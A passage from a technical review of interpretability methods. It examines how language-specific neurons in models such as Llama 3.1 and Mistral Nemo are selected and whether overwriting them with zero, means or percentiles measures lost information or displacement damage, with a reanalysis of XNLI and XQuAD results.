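The percentile may come from averages over whole sequences. The appendix defines it over the "activations for all sequences", each up to 512 tokens long, without specifying whether these are averages or single-token values. Averages vary much less than single-token activations, so single tokens could exceed the 90th percentile of the averages far more than 10% of the time. The score would then reflect the shape of the neuron's activation distribution. The share of tokens above the threshold could be close to half for a neuron whose activations are spread evenly around its mean, but would be small for one that is nearly always quiet and occasionally very active.

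Alternatively, all neurons may share one threshold, such as the 90th percentile of activations across a layer. The rule would then select any neuron that is often highly active on Hindi text, even if it is just as active on text in every other language.

A threshold that pooled several languages would come closer to measuring language specificity, but it would depend on which languages were included, and Mondal and colleagues describe their rule as independent of the set of languages. If it is, a neuron's score for Hindi comes from Hindi text alone and cannot show that the neuron responds differently to Hindi than to other languages. The published description is unclear about which version they used.

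It is also unclear which activations they recorded. Their average 5th percentile for Hindi in Llama 3.1 is −0.79, but a gate output cannot fall below about −0.28. The product can fall lower, but it is close to zero on most tokens, whereas these percentiles lie almost evenly on either side of a mean of −0.27. The numbers therefore look more like gate values from before SiLU. This doesn't affect LAPE, because SiLU preserves sign, but it does affect the choice of replacement value.

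Mondal and colleagues report that the 90p rule and LAPE select mostly different neurons, so an experiment on one set does not replicate an experiment on the other. It is unclear what the 90p neurons have in common, so a lower score after overwriting them may not be evidence about language-specific neurons.

| Rule | What gives a neuron a high rank | Number selected | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
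| LAPE | It is positive often, but only in a few languages | 1% of neurons across all languages | First and last layers in LLaMA-2, last layers in BLOOM |
| Average precision | Its average activation separates one language from the rest | 2,000 per language | First and last few layers |
| CRANE | It contributes strongly to the output on a few texts in one language | Not reported | Not reported |
| 90p | Unclear | The same number for each language | Largely different neurons from LAPE |

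### Testing for one feature at a time

None of these rules measures polysemanticity. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied it in language models with sparse probing, an early method. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a feature of the input, such as whether the text is French, from a model's activations. A sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If it works well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature, but if it needs several neurons, the feature is probably spread across them.

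Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found many features they could read only from combinations of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single broad feature, such as the language of the text.

Probing can show that a neuron responds to a particular feature, but it cannot list everything the neuron responds to, because researchers can only test for features they have thought of. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information. For example, a neuron could respond to negated sentences because they tend to be longer, while later layers get the information about negation from elsewhere.

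### Counting the features connected to a neuron

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) do not have to choose the features in advance. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature. The study's autoencoders have 32,768 directions for each part of each layer in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M.

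A list this long may split one feature into many directions, such as one for each breed of dog. Gong and colleagues therefore had a language model write a short description of each direction and grouped the directions with similar descriptions. They then counted how many groups each neuron was connected to, ignoring connections of strength 0.2 or less.

More than a third of the neurons with strong connections were connected to only one or two groups. Others were connected to dozens, and a few to over 500. These counts depend on the size of the autoencoder, the 0.2 cut-off and the quality of the descriptions. The neurons are coordinates of the activations the autoencoders take as input, including those from attention, so they may not be neurons in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. Still, the results show that polysemanticity varies widely within one model, so we can't infer how mixed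 a particular selection of neurons is just from knowing that the model has polysemantic neurons.

Gong and colleagues then set neurons' activations to zero or amplified them, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards or away from words associated with each neuron's features. In general, neurons with more feature groups had larger effects, but those with over 500 groups were an exception. Zeroing them had less effect than zeroing less polysemantic neurons, whereas amplifying them often had a far greater effect.

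Zeroing a neuron with 500 feature groups may not do the most harm, although it should if overwriting did harm mainly by removing a neuron's features. The formula for zeroing neurons in a small network suggests why. Suppose a connection strength of 0.2 means that a feature's direction, with length 1, has an entry of 0.2 on the neuron. Zeroing the neuron would then lower the feature's readout only from 1 to 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. But raising the neuron's activation by 10 would add 2 to all 500 readouts at once, whether or not the features were present.

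High polysemanticity may therefore make a model more sensitive to large shifts in a neuron's activation without making it depend much on the information that neuron carries. The comparison with fixed overwrites is not exact, because amplifying a neuron does not remove its variation. Gong and colleagues measured changes in predicted words, not task accuracy.

They also looked at which features share neurons. They asked two language models to look for an indirect association, such as cause and effect, between pairs of features whose descriptions were unrelated but whose directions overlapped strongly in both models studied. At least one found a plausible association in only 27.7% of about 459,000 pairs. The overlaps appear in two separately trained models, which suggests that they are not just accidents of each model's random starting weights. But they would be hard to guess from the features'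 meanings, so a researcher has to measure what else a Hindi neuron carries.

### Tasks that depend on a small set of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the view that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful for explaining a model, which leads many researchers to work with autoencoder features instead. They searched Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Mondal and colleagues studied, for a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons that is enough for the model to perform a particular task.

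The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and "does" higher than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Arora and colleagues measured this with m, the difference between the two verbs' scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation at the product site by an estimate of how strongly m depends on that activation. They kept the neurons with the highest results and overwrote all the others with their means. To compare the remaining preference with that of the full model, they calculated

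`faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)`

where m_none is the preference when every neuron is overwritten. If m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with every neuron overwritten and 3.65 with only the circuit left alone, faithfulness is 0.9.

They also did the reverse, overwriting the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone, and called the corresponding ratio completeness. If it is close to 0, overwriting just the circuit does about as much damage as overwriting every neuron.

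About 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons, or about one in 2,300, were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, after W_down has mixed the neurons together, they needed circuits about 100 times as large. They found similar patterns in two Gemma 2 models. In a different task, the model had to name the capital of the state a city is in. They found small groups of neurons that represent the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations.

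Overwriting neurons with fixed values can remove information that a task needs. Replacing 200 well-chosen neurons with their means removed nearly all of the feed-forward blocks' contribution to agreement. But a model can still do the task when hundreds of thousands of other neurons are replaced with their means, which would not be possible if every neuron carried a little information about everything.

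The result is limited because the test sentences follow four simple templates, and agreement needs much less information than reading a passage. The means come from a dataset of examples, so if these follow the same templates, the overwritten neurons still carry whatever the sentences have in common. The attention parts of the model also continue to work normally. A small circuit doesn't prove that its neurons have only one function, since the same 200 neurons could respond to dozens of other features that don't matter for agreement.

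### What a language score leaves open

Two hypothetical neurons could both be positive on 72% of Hindi tokens and 4% of English and French tokens. The first has an activation of about 0.5 whenever it is positive. The second does too, except on Hindi negation words, where its activation rises to 4. Their LAPE scores would be identical, because LAPE counts only how often an activation is positive. A ranking by average precision would also reflect little of the difference, because negation words are rare and averaging over a whole text would mostly hide their effect.

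Replacing the first neuron's activation with 0.5 would remove information about which language the text is in and almost nothing else. Doing the same to the second would also remove a signal for negation, which an inference task could well need. A language-based rule would select both neurons without distinguishing between them. CRANE might distinguish them if negation affected the output in its sample of Hindi texts, but we couldn't tell from a high relevance value that negation was the reason.

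To find out, a researcher could probe the selected neurons for negation, using only Hindi sentences, half of them negated and the two halves matched for length and topic. A neuron that only identified the language would not improve the probe's accuracy, because every sentence would be in Hindi. If the probe succeeded, the researcher would then probe the remaining neurons to see whether they also carried this information.

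The circuit method would give a more direct answer, because it measures which neurons the task relies on. A researcher could find the neurons that support Hindi inference and count how many of them are on the list of Hindi neurons. If the list contained 1% of the model's neurons and were unrelated to the task, it would include only about two neurons from a circuit of 200.

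## Choosing the replacement value

After choosing which neurons to overwrite, researchers need a value to replace each activation. Tang and colleagues used zero, while Mondal and colleagues used means and percentiles. The choice can change the measured damage more than a hundredfold.

### Why every constant removes the same information

At the product site, neuron i adds its column d_i, scaled by g_i u_i, to the residual stream. Overwriting the product with a constant c changes the block's output to

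`output = (what the other neurons add) + c d_i`

Replacing a neuron's activation with the constant c gives an output that differs by (c − c') d_i from the output with the constant c'. This difference is the same vector for every token, so if two texts lead to different outputs with one constant, they also do with the other. Neither output depends on the neuron's original activation.

Replacing a neuron's activations with the mean, P90 or P10 removes the same information in each case. Any difference in scores must therefore come from displacement, the distance between the constant and the values the neuron would have had.

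A large shift can still make later layers lose information, because they are non-linear and an unusual input could push their neurons into a range where they no longer respond to differences. If the chosen neurons are in several layers, the argument holds exactly only for the first of those layers, because a shift there changes the input to the later ones. In both cases the shift causes the extra loss, and a better constant would avoid it.

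For a single neuron with product h, the average squared displacement has two parts:

`average of (c − h)² = variance of h + (c − mean of h)²`

If a neuron's activation is replaced with a constant c, the average squared distance between the original activation and c is the activation's variance plus the squared difference between c and the mean. Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero when c is the mean, so the mean minimises the average squared distance. The median minimises the average distance.

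### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, apply a similar distinction to any part of a network. They say that disabling a part by replacing its output, usually called ablation, can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input that the model would have used. Spoofing, their name for the damage that displacement does, inserts false information. The replacement can make the model treat the input like a different input, or it can conflict with the rest of the network and produce activations unlike any in training.

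Removing a component's information has a different effect from replacing it with misleading information. Suppose a model has two possible inputs, each with its own correct answer, and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component gives no information, the model should assign each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

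Write L(c) for the average loss that results from replacing a component's output with the constant c, and c* for the constant with the lowest loss. Then

`L(c) = L(c*) + (L(c) − L(c*))`

Li and Janson call replacement with c* optimal ablation. They attribute all of the excess, the bracketed term, to spoofing, because c* contains no more information about the input than c does. The remaining term, L(c*), is an upper limit on the damage from deletion, since even the best constant may cause a little spoofing.

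Resampling replaces an activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input. It inserts only values that the component really produces, but on average it also does at least as much damage as the best constant, because its average loss is an average of L over the values drawn, which cannot be lower than the minimum of L.

Li and Janson measured the excess in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn and measured the loss as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after each ablation. This divergence is zero if the predictions stay the same.

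| Replacement | Average loss | Share that remains under the best constant, for the median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% |
| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 18% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33% |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation was excess. The average loss fell even more, by 91%, so the components with the largest losses must have had an especially large excess.

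These proportions may not carry over to neurons. The output of an attention head or block is a vector at each position, so finding the best constant means adjusting many numbers, whereas a single neuron has only one. But an experiment that overwrites thousands of neurons has thousands of constants to adjust, and any of them could be chosen badly.

### What changes at the gate site

If a researcher overwrites the gate's output g_i with c instead, neuron i contributes

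`c u_i d_i, where u_i is entry i of W_up x`

Unless c is zero, this makes the neuron a linear unit, which adds d_i on every token in proportion to the component of the block's input x along one direction.

A negative constant also reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution wherever the gate would have been positive. The reversed contribution is usually small, because a SiLU gate's output is never below about −0.28. But the reversal happens on the tokens where the neuron normally contributes most.

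The equal-information argument changes slightly here. Replacing g_i with any constant removes its variation, but replacing it with zero also removes u_i. Zero therefore removes at least as much information as any other constant. If zero does less damage than the mean or P90, the extra damage must come from what those values add.

However, the added interference is harder to describe than at the product site. Two constants, c and c', here give outputs that differ by (c − c') u_i d_i, which changes in size and sign from token to token. A later layer would receive something that looks like a signal rather than a steady shift.

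The mean also loses its special status. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under squared error if the model's output depends linearly on the component, and if the strength of this dependence is unrelated to the component's value. At the gate site, u_i sets the strength, and it comes from the same input x as the gate. Minimising the average of (g_i u_i − c u_i)² gives

`c* = average of (g_i u_i²) / average of u_i²`

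This is a weighted mean of the gate's outputs, in which tokens with a large u_i count for more. It equals the ordinary mean only if g_i and u_i² are uncorrelated.

### One neuron under four replacement values

The eleven invented gate activations used earlier, from −0.27 to 4.50, have a mean of 0.60, a P90 of 2.40 and a P10 of −0.25. To get products, give the same tokens, in the same order, these values of u_i:

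2, −1, 1, −1, −3, −1, −1, 2, −2, 1.5, 2

The eleven products then have a mean of 1.00, a P90 of 3.60 and a P10 of −0.54. Take two of the tokens. On token A, the gate is wide open at 4.50 and u_i is 2, so the neuron adds 9.00 times its column. On token B, the gate is nearly closed at −0.10 and u_i is −3, so it adds only 0.30 times its column. The table shows what it adds after each overwrite:

| Replacement | Gate site: A | Gate site: B | Product site: A | Product site: B |
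|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.00 | 0.30 | 9.00 | 0.30 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.20 | −1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P90 | 4.80 | −7.20 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| P10 | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

At the gate site, P90 changes the neuron's contribution on token B from 0.30 to −7.20, so a neuron that added almost nothing now makes a large contribution in the opposite direction. The gap between its contributions on the two tokens grows from 8.70 to 12.00, so holding the gate constant makes the neuron's contribution vary more.

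Over all eleven tokens, we can split the average squared error in the neuron's contribution as Li and Janson split the loss:

| Replacement | Gate site: error | Gate site: excess | Product site: error | Product site: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 7.2 | 0 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.3 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Zero | 8.8 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| P10 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| P90 | 15.3 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.8 |

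The best constant is 0.74 at the gate site and 1.00, the mean, at the product site. About half of the error under P90 is excess. The mean does well here because squared error heavily weights the few tokens with large activations. If occasional large errors harmed a model less than small errors on every token, zero or the median could do better.

Replacing activations with their 90th percentile (P90) is even less realistic when many neurons are overwritten at once. On ordinary text, each neuron exceeds its own P90 on about one token in ten, so on an average token about 100 out of 1,000 neurons would exceed theirs. Setting all 1,000 to their P90 creates a combination that ordinary text would almost never produce, although each value is unremarkable by itself.

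### Zero and the mean in trained networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of replacement values in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They trained convolutional networks to classify small images, then clamped more and more feature maps (grids of activations, each from one filter) to either zero or their mean activation. Zero did significantly less damage, so they used it in the rest of their experiments. They also warned that performance would probably suffer drastically if the fixed value was one the unit rarely took.

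Replacing activations with the mean likely did more damage than replacing them with zero because these networks use ReLU, which outputs exactly zero when a unit's feature is absent. The mean of a ReLU unit is a low positive value, as if the feature were always faintly present. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation. But both replacements were constants, which remove the same information from a unit, so at least some of the damage from the mean was not caused by lost information.

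Comparisons on language models have given mixed results. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) overwrote randomly selected attention neurons in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, increasing the number in steps of 10%. Setting each neuron to its most common value (the peak of its distribution) did the least damage, followed closely by the mean and then zero. Resampling did by far the most damage, although it removes no more information than replacement with a constant.

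For components larger than neurons, replacing activations with zero is usually considered more disruptive than replacing them with the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that a component irrelevant to the task may still write something to the residual stream that is common to all inputs, and later components may malfunction without it. The mean preserves this common part. When the study used zero to choose which heads and blocks to remove to make a smaller model, it had to keep more of them to maintain performance.

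Replacing activations with zero or with their mean should give similar results when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) overwrote the 1% of units most responsive to grammar with each value and compared the resulting falls in accuracy across many grammatical tests. In five model families whose mean activations were close to zero, including Llama and Mistral, the correlations between the two sets of results were 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where means often differ significantly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

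Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a similar check for neurons at the product site. They looked for circuits in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. They overwrote the neurons in each circuit with either zero or the mean and measured the fall in accuracy on every task. The falls under zero and mean replacement had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.98, depending on how they found the circuits and how strictly they defined them.

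Some estimates still changed noticeably with the replacement value. Li and Subramani measured how much more accuracy fell when they replaced a circuit's neurons than when they replaced random neurons, as a share of the model's original accuracy. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, this difference was 0.49 with zero replacement and 0.36 with mean replacement in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. The average across models fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, and with the other method it was 0.49 for both values. They also measured how much more accuracy a task lost when they replaced its own circuit than when they replaced another task's. This gap was larger with mean replacement, at 36 points compared with 29 with zero replacement for one method, and 31 compared with 27 for the other.

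The pattern is similar in a bigger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) overwrote the 0.1% of its neurons most important for each of several domains. When the language neurons were overwritten, accuracy on language tasks fell by 8.5 points with zeros, 6.2 with mean values and 19.6 with counterfactual values. Accuracy on other domains' tasks fell by less than one point on average in all three cases. The replacement value therefore changed the damage to language tasks about threefold, but it didn't change the conclusion about which tasks relied on the neurons.

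Mondal and colleagues make a claim about what causes the damage, and similar results from zero and mean replacement are weaker evidence about the cause. If both values are close to a neuron's usual activations, both replacements change the activations little and should give similar scores. A high percentile is much further from the usual activations, and none of these comparisons tested one.

### Which text the mean comes from

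A neuron's mean activation depends on the text researchers average over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean ablation removes only what varies across this text, because anything constant stays in the mean.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a researcher's conclusion about whether part of a model is needed. In one example, a tiny transformer computes what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. One of its connections carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling, which substitutes activations from another input, leaves the positions intact, so a researcher would conclude that the connection is unnecessary. Substituting zero removes the positions, and the connection then appears essential. Both conclusions are correct, because resampling tests whether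 the model needs information that varies between inputs, while zero tests whether it needs anything the connection carries.

Miller and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. The researchers who found the circuit had reported that 87% remained, but reasonable changes to the method gave results from below 0% to above 100%. Scores were consistently lower with resampling than with the mean, and with the mean they rose steadily as the reference set grew.

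For language-specific neurons, the most important property of the reference text is its language. When every item in a test is in Hindi, overwriting a Hindi neuron with its mean on Hindi text removes its variation across items but leaves it at a level typical of Hindi, so later layers can still detect the language. Overwriting it with its mean on other languages removes the same variation but also inserts false information about the language, because it moves the neuron to a level typical of text that is not Hindi.

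*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows that the choice of replacement value can make a large difference. The study selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations on one language overlapped little with those on six others. It then overwrote the same neurons' activations at the gate site with either zero or their means on the other languages, and measured the rise in NLL on Wikipedia text in the neurons' own language.

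| Neurons for | Mean on own language | Mean on other languages | NLL rise: zero | NLL rise: other languages' mean | Excess, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 1.466 | 99% |
| Spanish | 1.17 | −0.01 | 0.165 | 1.843 | 91% |
| French | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.297 | 1.208 | 75% |
| Japanese | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.834 | 1.596 | 48% |
| Vietnamese | 1.08 | −0.02 | 0.881 | 1.662 | 47% |
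| Indonesian | 1.05 | −0.04 | 0.419 | 0.605 | 31% |

The last column follows from Li and Janson's inequality. The best set of constants cannot raise NLL more than setting the gates to zero does, so for English it raises NLL by at most 0.011. At least 99% of the rise under the other languages' means is therefore excess. The model can predict English almost as well without the variation in these 188 gates, but does much worse when they have the values typical of other languages.

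Displacement can explain the English result. The neurons average 0.05 on English text, so setting them to zero hardly changes them, while setting them to the other languages' mean of 0.69 changes them much more. The French and Spanish results are harder to explain. The average of the other languages' means is almost zero for these neurons, yet using those means did four times as much damage as zero in French and eleven times as much in Spanish. Averaging over hundreds of neurons may hide a few whose means are well above or below zero, but we can't check this because the study does not report the damage neuron by neuron.

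Moving random neurons equally far had almost no effect in the same study, so distance alone does not explain the high NLL. The direction of the shift also seems to matter, which fits the kind of spoofing where a model treats its input as if it were a different input. If so, the neurons carry language information that the model uses, but a high NLL after this overwrite does not show that the model needed that information to predict the text.

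The study also selected neurons at the product site and overwrote the same neurons at each site in turn. Damage to the target language was 194 times the damage to other languages at the gate site, but 97 times at the product site. The study attributes the fall to smaller displacements, since a typical neuron's means differ between languages about a quarter as much at the product site.

A researcher testing whether Hindi neurons carry information for an inference task would want a mean that keeps everything except that information. The reference text should be in Hindi and in the same prompt format as the test, with equal numbers of the three answers. It should include both negated and unnegated sentences, so that the mean does not favour either, and it should not share examples with the test.

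Token position also matters. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position from 20,000 samples, but pooled the later positions because their prompts varied in length. Otherwise, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone and identified it. They also left the constant token at the start of every prompt unchanged, because attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal. Li and Subramani used altered prompts with different correct answers as their reference text, such as multiple-choice questions with the options reordered.

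Researchers need to record the mean at the site where they will insert it. For example, Mondal and colleagues' 5th percentile of −0.79 looks like a value from before SiLU. Inserted there, it gives an ordinary gate output of −0.25. Inserted after SiLU, −0.79 would be almost three times as far below zero as the lowest output the gate can produce. Wherever the gate would have been open, it would reverse the neuron's contribution much more strongly than −0.25 would.

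### What speaks for each value

| Replacement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silences the neuron at both sites and needs no data | Also removes anything the neuron adds on every input |
| Mean | Keeps average squared displacement low | Depends on the reference text and may be a value the neuron rarely takes |
| Median | Stays close to typical values when a few activations are very high | Also depends on the reference text, and ignores how large the high activations are |
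| P10 | Close to the usual value of a mostly closed gate | Can be a substantial negative push at the product site |
| P90 | Shows what happens when the neuron is always highly active | Causes a large displacement on most tokens |
| Resampled value | Uses only values the neuron really takes | Inserts information about a different input |
| Best constant | Gives the tightest limit on the damage from lost information | Takes training to find and depends on the task |

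Zero also gave more stable results than the mean in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which overwrote neurons in models that score other models' answers. Most SiLU gate activations are already close to zero, so on a typical token, replacing them with zero should disturb the network less than replacing them with the mean.

Setting a neuron to P90 is a reasonable way to test whether high activity in that neuron pushes a model's output towards Hindi. But if the model's score on a Hindi test falls, researchers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from losing the neuron's variation and how much comes from its constant high activity.

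To find the best constants, Li and Janson start from the means and adjust them by gradient descent, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The search may miss the constants that do the least damage, but any it finds give an upper limit on the damage from deletion. Because accuracy changes in jumps, a researcher would minimise a smooth loss on some XNLI items and then measure accuracy on the rest. If accuracy recovered almost completely, the model would not need the variation in those neurons for the test, even if its score had fallen far under P90.

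## The percentile experiment on inference and question answering

Mondal and colleagues tested whether holding a language's neurons at a typical or high level would raise scores in languages that models handle badly. They overwrote the same neurons with each of eight constants, so their tables also allow a rough version of the search for a best constant. If a model loses accuracy under one constant but keeps it under another, the task did not need the gate variation that both constants removed.

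### Design

The two models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Mondal and colleagues loaded both in 4-bit precision, which stores each weight as one of 16 values to save memory. They then fine-tuned the models on English task data with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, here in the attention layers. They used 100,000 English sentence pairs for XNLI and the full English training set for XQuAD, the question-answering test.

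The researchers tested the fine-tuned models in other languages without further training. The XNLI tests were in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, and the XQuAD tests were in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese. These were the languages with the lowest scores on each task.

During a test in Hindi, for example, they overwrote the Hindi neurons, chosen either by LAPE or by their 90p rule. They replaced each neuron's activation with a constant, which was either zero or the mean, 5th, 10th, 25th, 75th, 90th or 95th percentile of that neuron's activations on Wikipedia text. Two models, two selection rules and three languages give twelve combinations for each task. The 4-bit rounding and the fine-tuning are the same for every constant, so they cannot explain why one constant does more damage than another.

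This table shows nine of the 24 combinations under the five conditions that the main part of the paper focuses on. XNLI scores are accuracy, and XQuAD scores are exact match with F1 in brackets.

| Task, model, rule, language | No overwrite | P10 | Mean | P90 | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Llama, LAPE, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Llama, LAPE, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
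| XNLI, Mistral, LAPE, Hindi | 76.1 | 72.4 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.9 |
| XNLI, Mistral, 90p, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 40.7 | 67.4 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
| XQuAD, Llama, LAPE, Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 37 (62.8) | 40 (65.5) | 36 (65.4) | 23 (49.9) |
| XQuAD, Llama, LAPE, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 33 (63.2) | 10 (62.8) | 3 (56.1) | 33 (63.2) |
| XQuAD, Llama, 90p, Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 50 (73.6) | 61 (80.7) | 56 (78.8) | 55 (78.5) |
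| XQuAD, Mistral, LAPE, Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 11 (41.2) | 42 (76.8) | 40 (75.0) | 13 (45.0) |
| XQuAD, Mistral, 90p, Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 0 (6.5) | 11 (43.3) | 29 (63.9) | 39 (74.5) |

Across all twelve combinations and these four constants, 37 of 48 XNLI scores moved by less than 3 points. With Llama and LAPE, none moved by more than 2.8. The tables give no error margins. Even if the test used all 7,500 XNLI pairs, an accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of about half a point. For an exact-match score near 40% on XQuAD's 1,190 questions, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. Changes of a few tenths of a point on XNLI, or of a point or two on XQuAD, therefore mean little.

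The paper's tables support its main conclusion that these overwrites do not reliably improve performance. Replacing activations with the mean raised only five of the 24 scores, and the largest gain was 5 points of exact match. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the result as "limited gains". *Language Arithmetics* reported improvements with the same two models when it added a language's mean activation to the existing activation instead of replacing it.

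Mondal and colleagues write that the other scores fell because the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them "removes essential information required for solving the task".

### The same neurons under different constants

The Vietnamese neurons that the 90p rule selected in Mistral are the hardest case for this explanation. Replacing their activations with P10 lowered XNLI accuracy from 80.5% to 40.7%. Guessing would give about 33%, so the model lost 84% of its margin above chance. Replacing the same activations with P90 gave 81.1%, slightly more than with no overwrite. Either constant removes the gates' variation between sentences, so the 40-point gap between the two results comes from the constant's value rather than the lost variation.

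Subtracting the best score under any of the eight constants from the score with no overwrite gives the same comparison for every combination. Like the loss under Li and Janson's best constant, this difference is an upper limit on how much the model depended on the variation.

On XNLI, the best constant came within 1.6 points of the unmodified model in all twelve combinations, and matched or beat it in seven. On XQuAD, it came within 1.2 points of the original F1 in eleven of the twelve, and matched or beat it in nine. The exception is Llama with the Chinese LAPE neurons, where even the best constant lowered F1 from 77.5 to 67.8.

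Picking the best of eight scores after the fact favours lucky results, so the true ceilings are probably a little higher. But each run used the same statistic for every neuron, and searching for each neuron's constant separately might work better, including on the Chinese exception.

These ceilings apply only to variation in the gate. If the overwrite was at the gate site, a constant other than zero still lets information through in u_i, the other factor in the neuron's product. The statistics also come from text in the neurons' own language, so overwriting with them can leave the neurons at a level typical of that language. A model could depend on this level, or on u_i, and still score well when the mean replaces the activations.

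Setting the neurons to zero removes both.

### Does zero do little harm?

Mondal and colleagues observe that setting neuron activations to zero does not lower task scores much, whereas setting them to P10 clearly does. They conclude that zero may not truly deactivate a neuron.

The observation holds on XNLI, where replacing activations with zero lowered the score by 0.9 points on average and never by more than 1.6. It also holds on XQuAD for the neurons selected by the 90p rule, where exact match changed by between −5 and +1 points.

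It does not hold on XQuAD for the LAPE neurons. Zero lowered exact match in all six of those combinations, by 9 to 33 points. In Mistral, exact match fell from 39 to 13 for Vietnamese and from 47 to 14 for Chinese. F1 also fell, by an average of 16.5 points.

Replacing activations with P10 sometimes does less harm than replacing them with zero. With the Hindi LAPE neurons, P10 left XQuAD exact match at 37 in Llama and 36 in Mistral, while zero lowered it to 23 and 22. P10 was also less harmful than zero for Mistral's Chinese neurons.

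The conclusion that zero fails to deactivate a neuron has a further problem, because a neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the residual stream at either site and is therefore switched off. If the score holds up, the simplest explanation is that the task did not need the neuron. The opposite conclusion is justified only if the task did need it, and the only evidence for that is the damage from P10. But P10 can also do damage by pushing a neuron the task does not need to a level that disturbs everything downstream.

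This applies to the largest effects in the tables. Setting the 90p neurons in Mistral to P10 reduced exact match to 0 in all three languages, while setting them to zero left it at 39, 33 and 48, compared with 39, 38 and 47 for the unmodified model. The model needs very little from those neurons for XQuAD, but holding them at P10 still ruins its answers.

The LAPE neurons are different, and the full set of constants helps to explain how. This table gives exact match on XQuAD, with the statistics running roughly from low to high and zero in a separate column:

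| LAPE neurons | No overwrite | P5 | P10 | P25 | Mean | P75 | P90 | P95 | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 4 | 10 | 39 | 40 | 36 | 31 | 28 | 32 |
| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 38 | 37 | 39 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 23 |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 | 20 | 33 | 22 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 33 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 | 10 | 11 | 37 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 39 | 13 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 38 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 22 |
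| Mistral, Chinese | 47 | 1 | 24 | 35 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

In the two Hindi rows, replacing activations with any of the seven statistics gives scores between 34 and 40, and only replacing them with zero does serious damage. A plausible explanation is that zero lies below even the 5th percentile for most of these neurons, meaning that they are positive on more than 95% of Hindi text, since LAPE selects neurons that are often positive in one language. If zero were in the middle of their usual range, we would expect it to be harmless too, like the values on either side of it.

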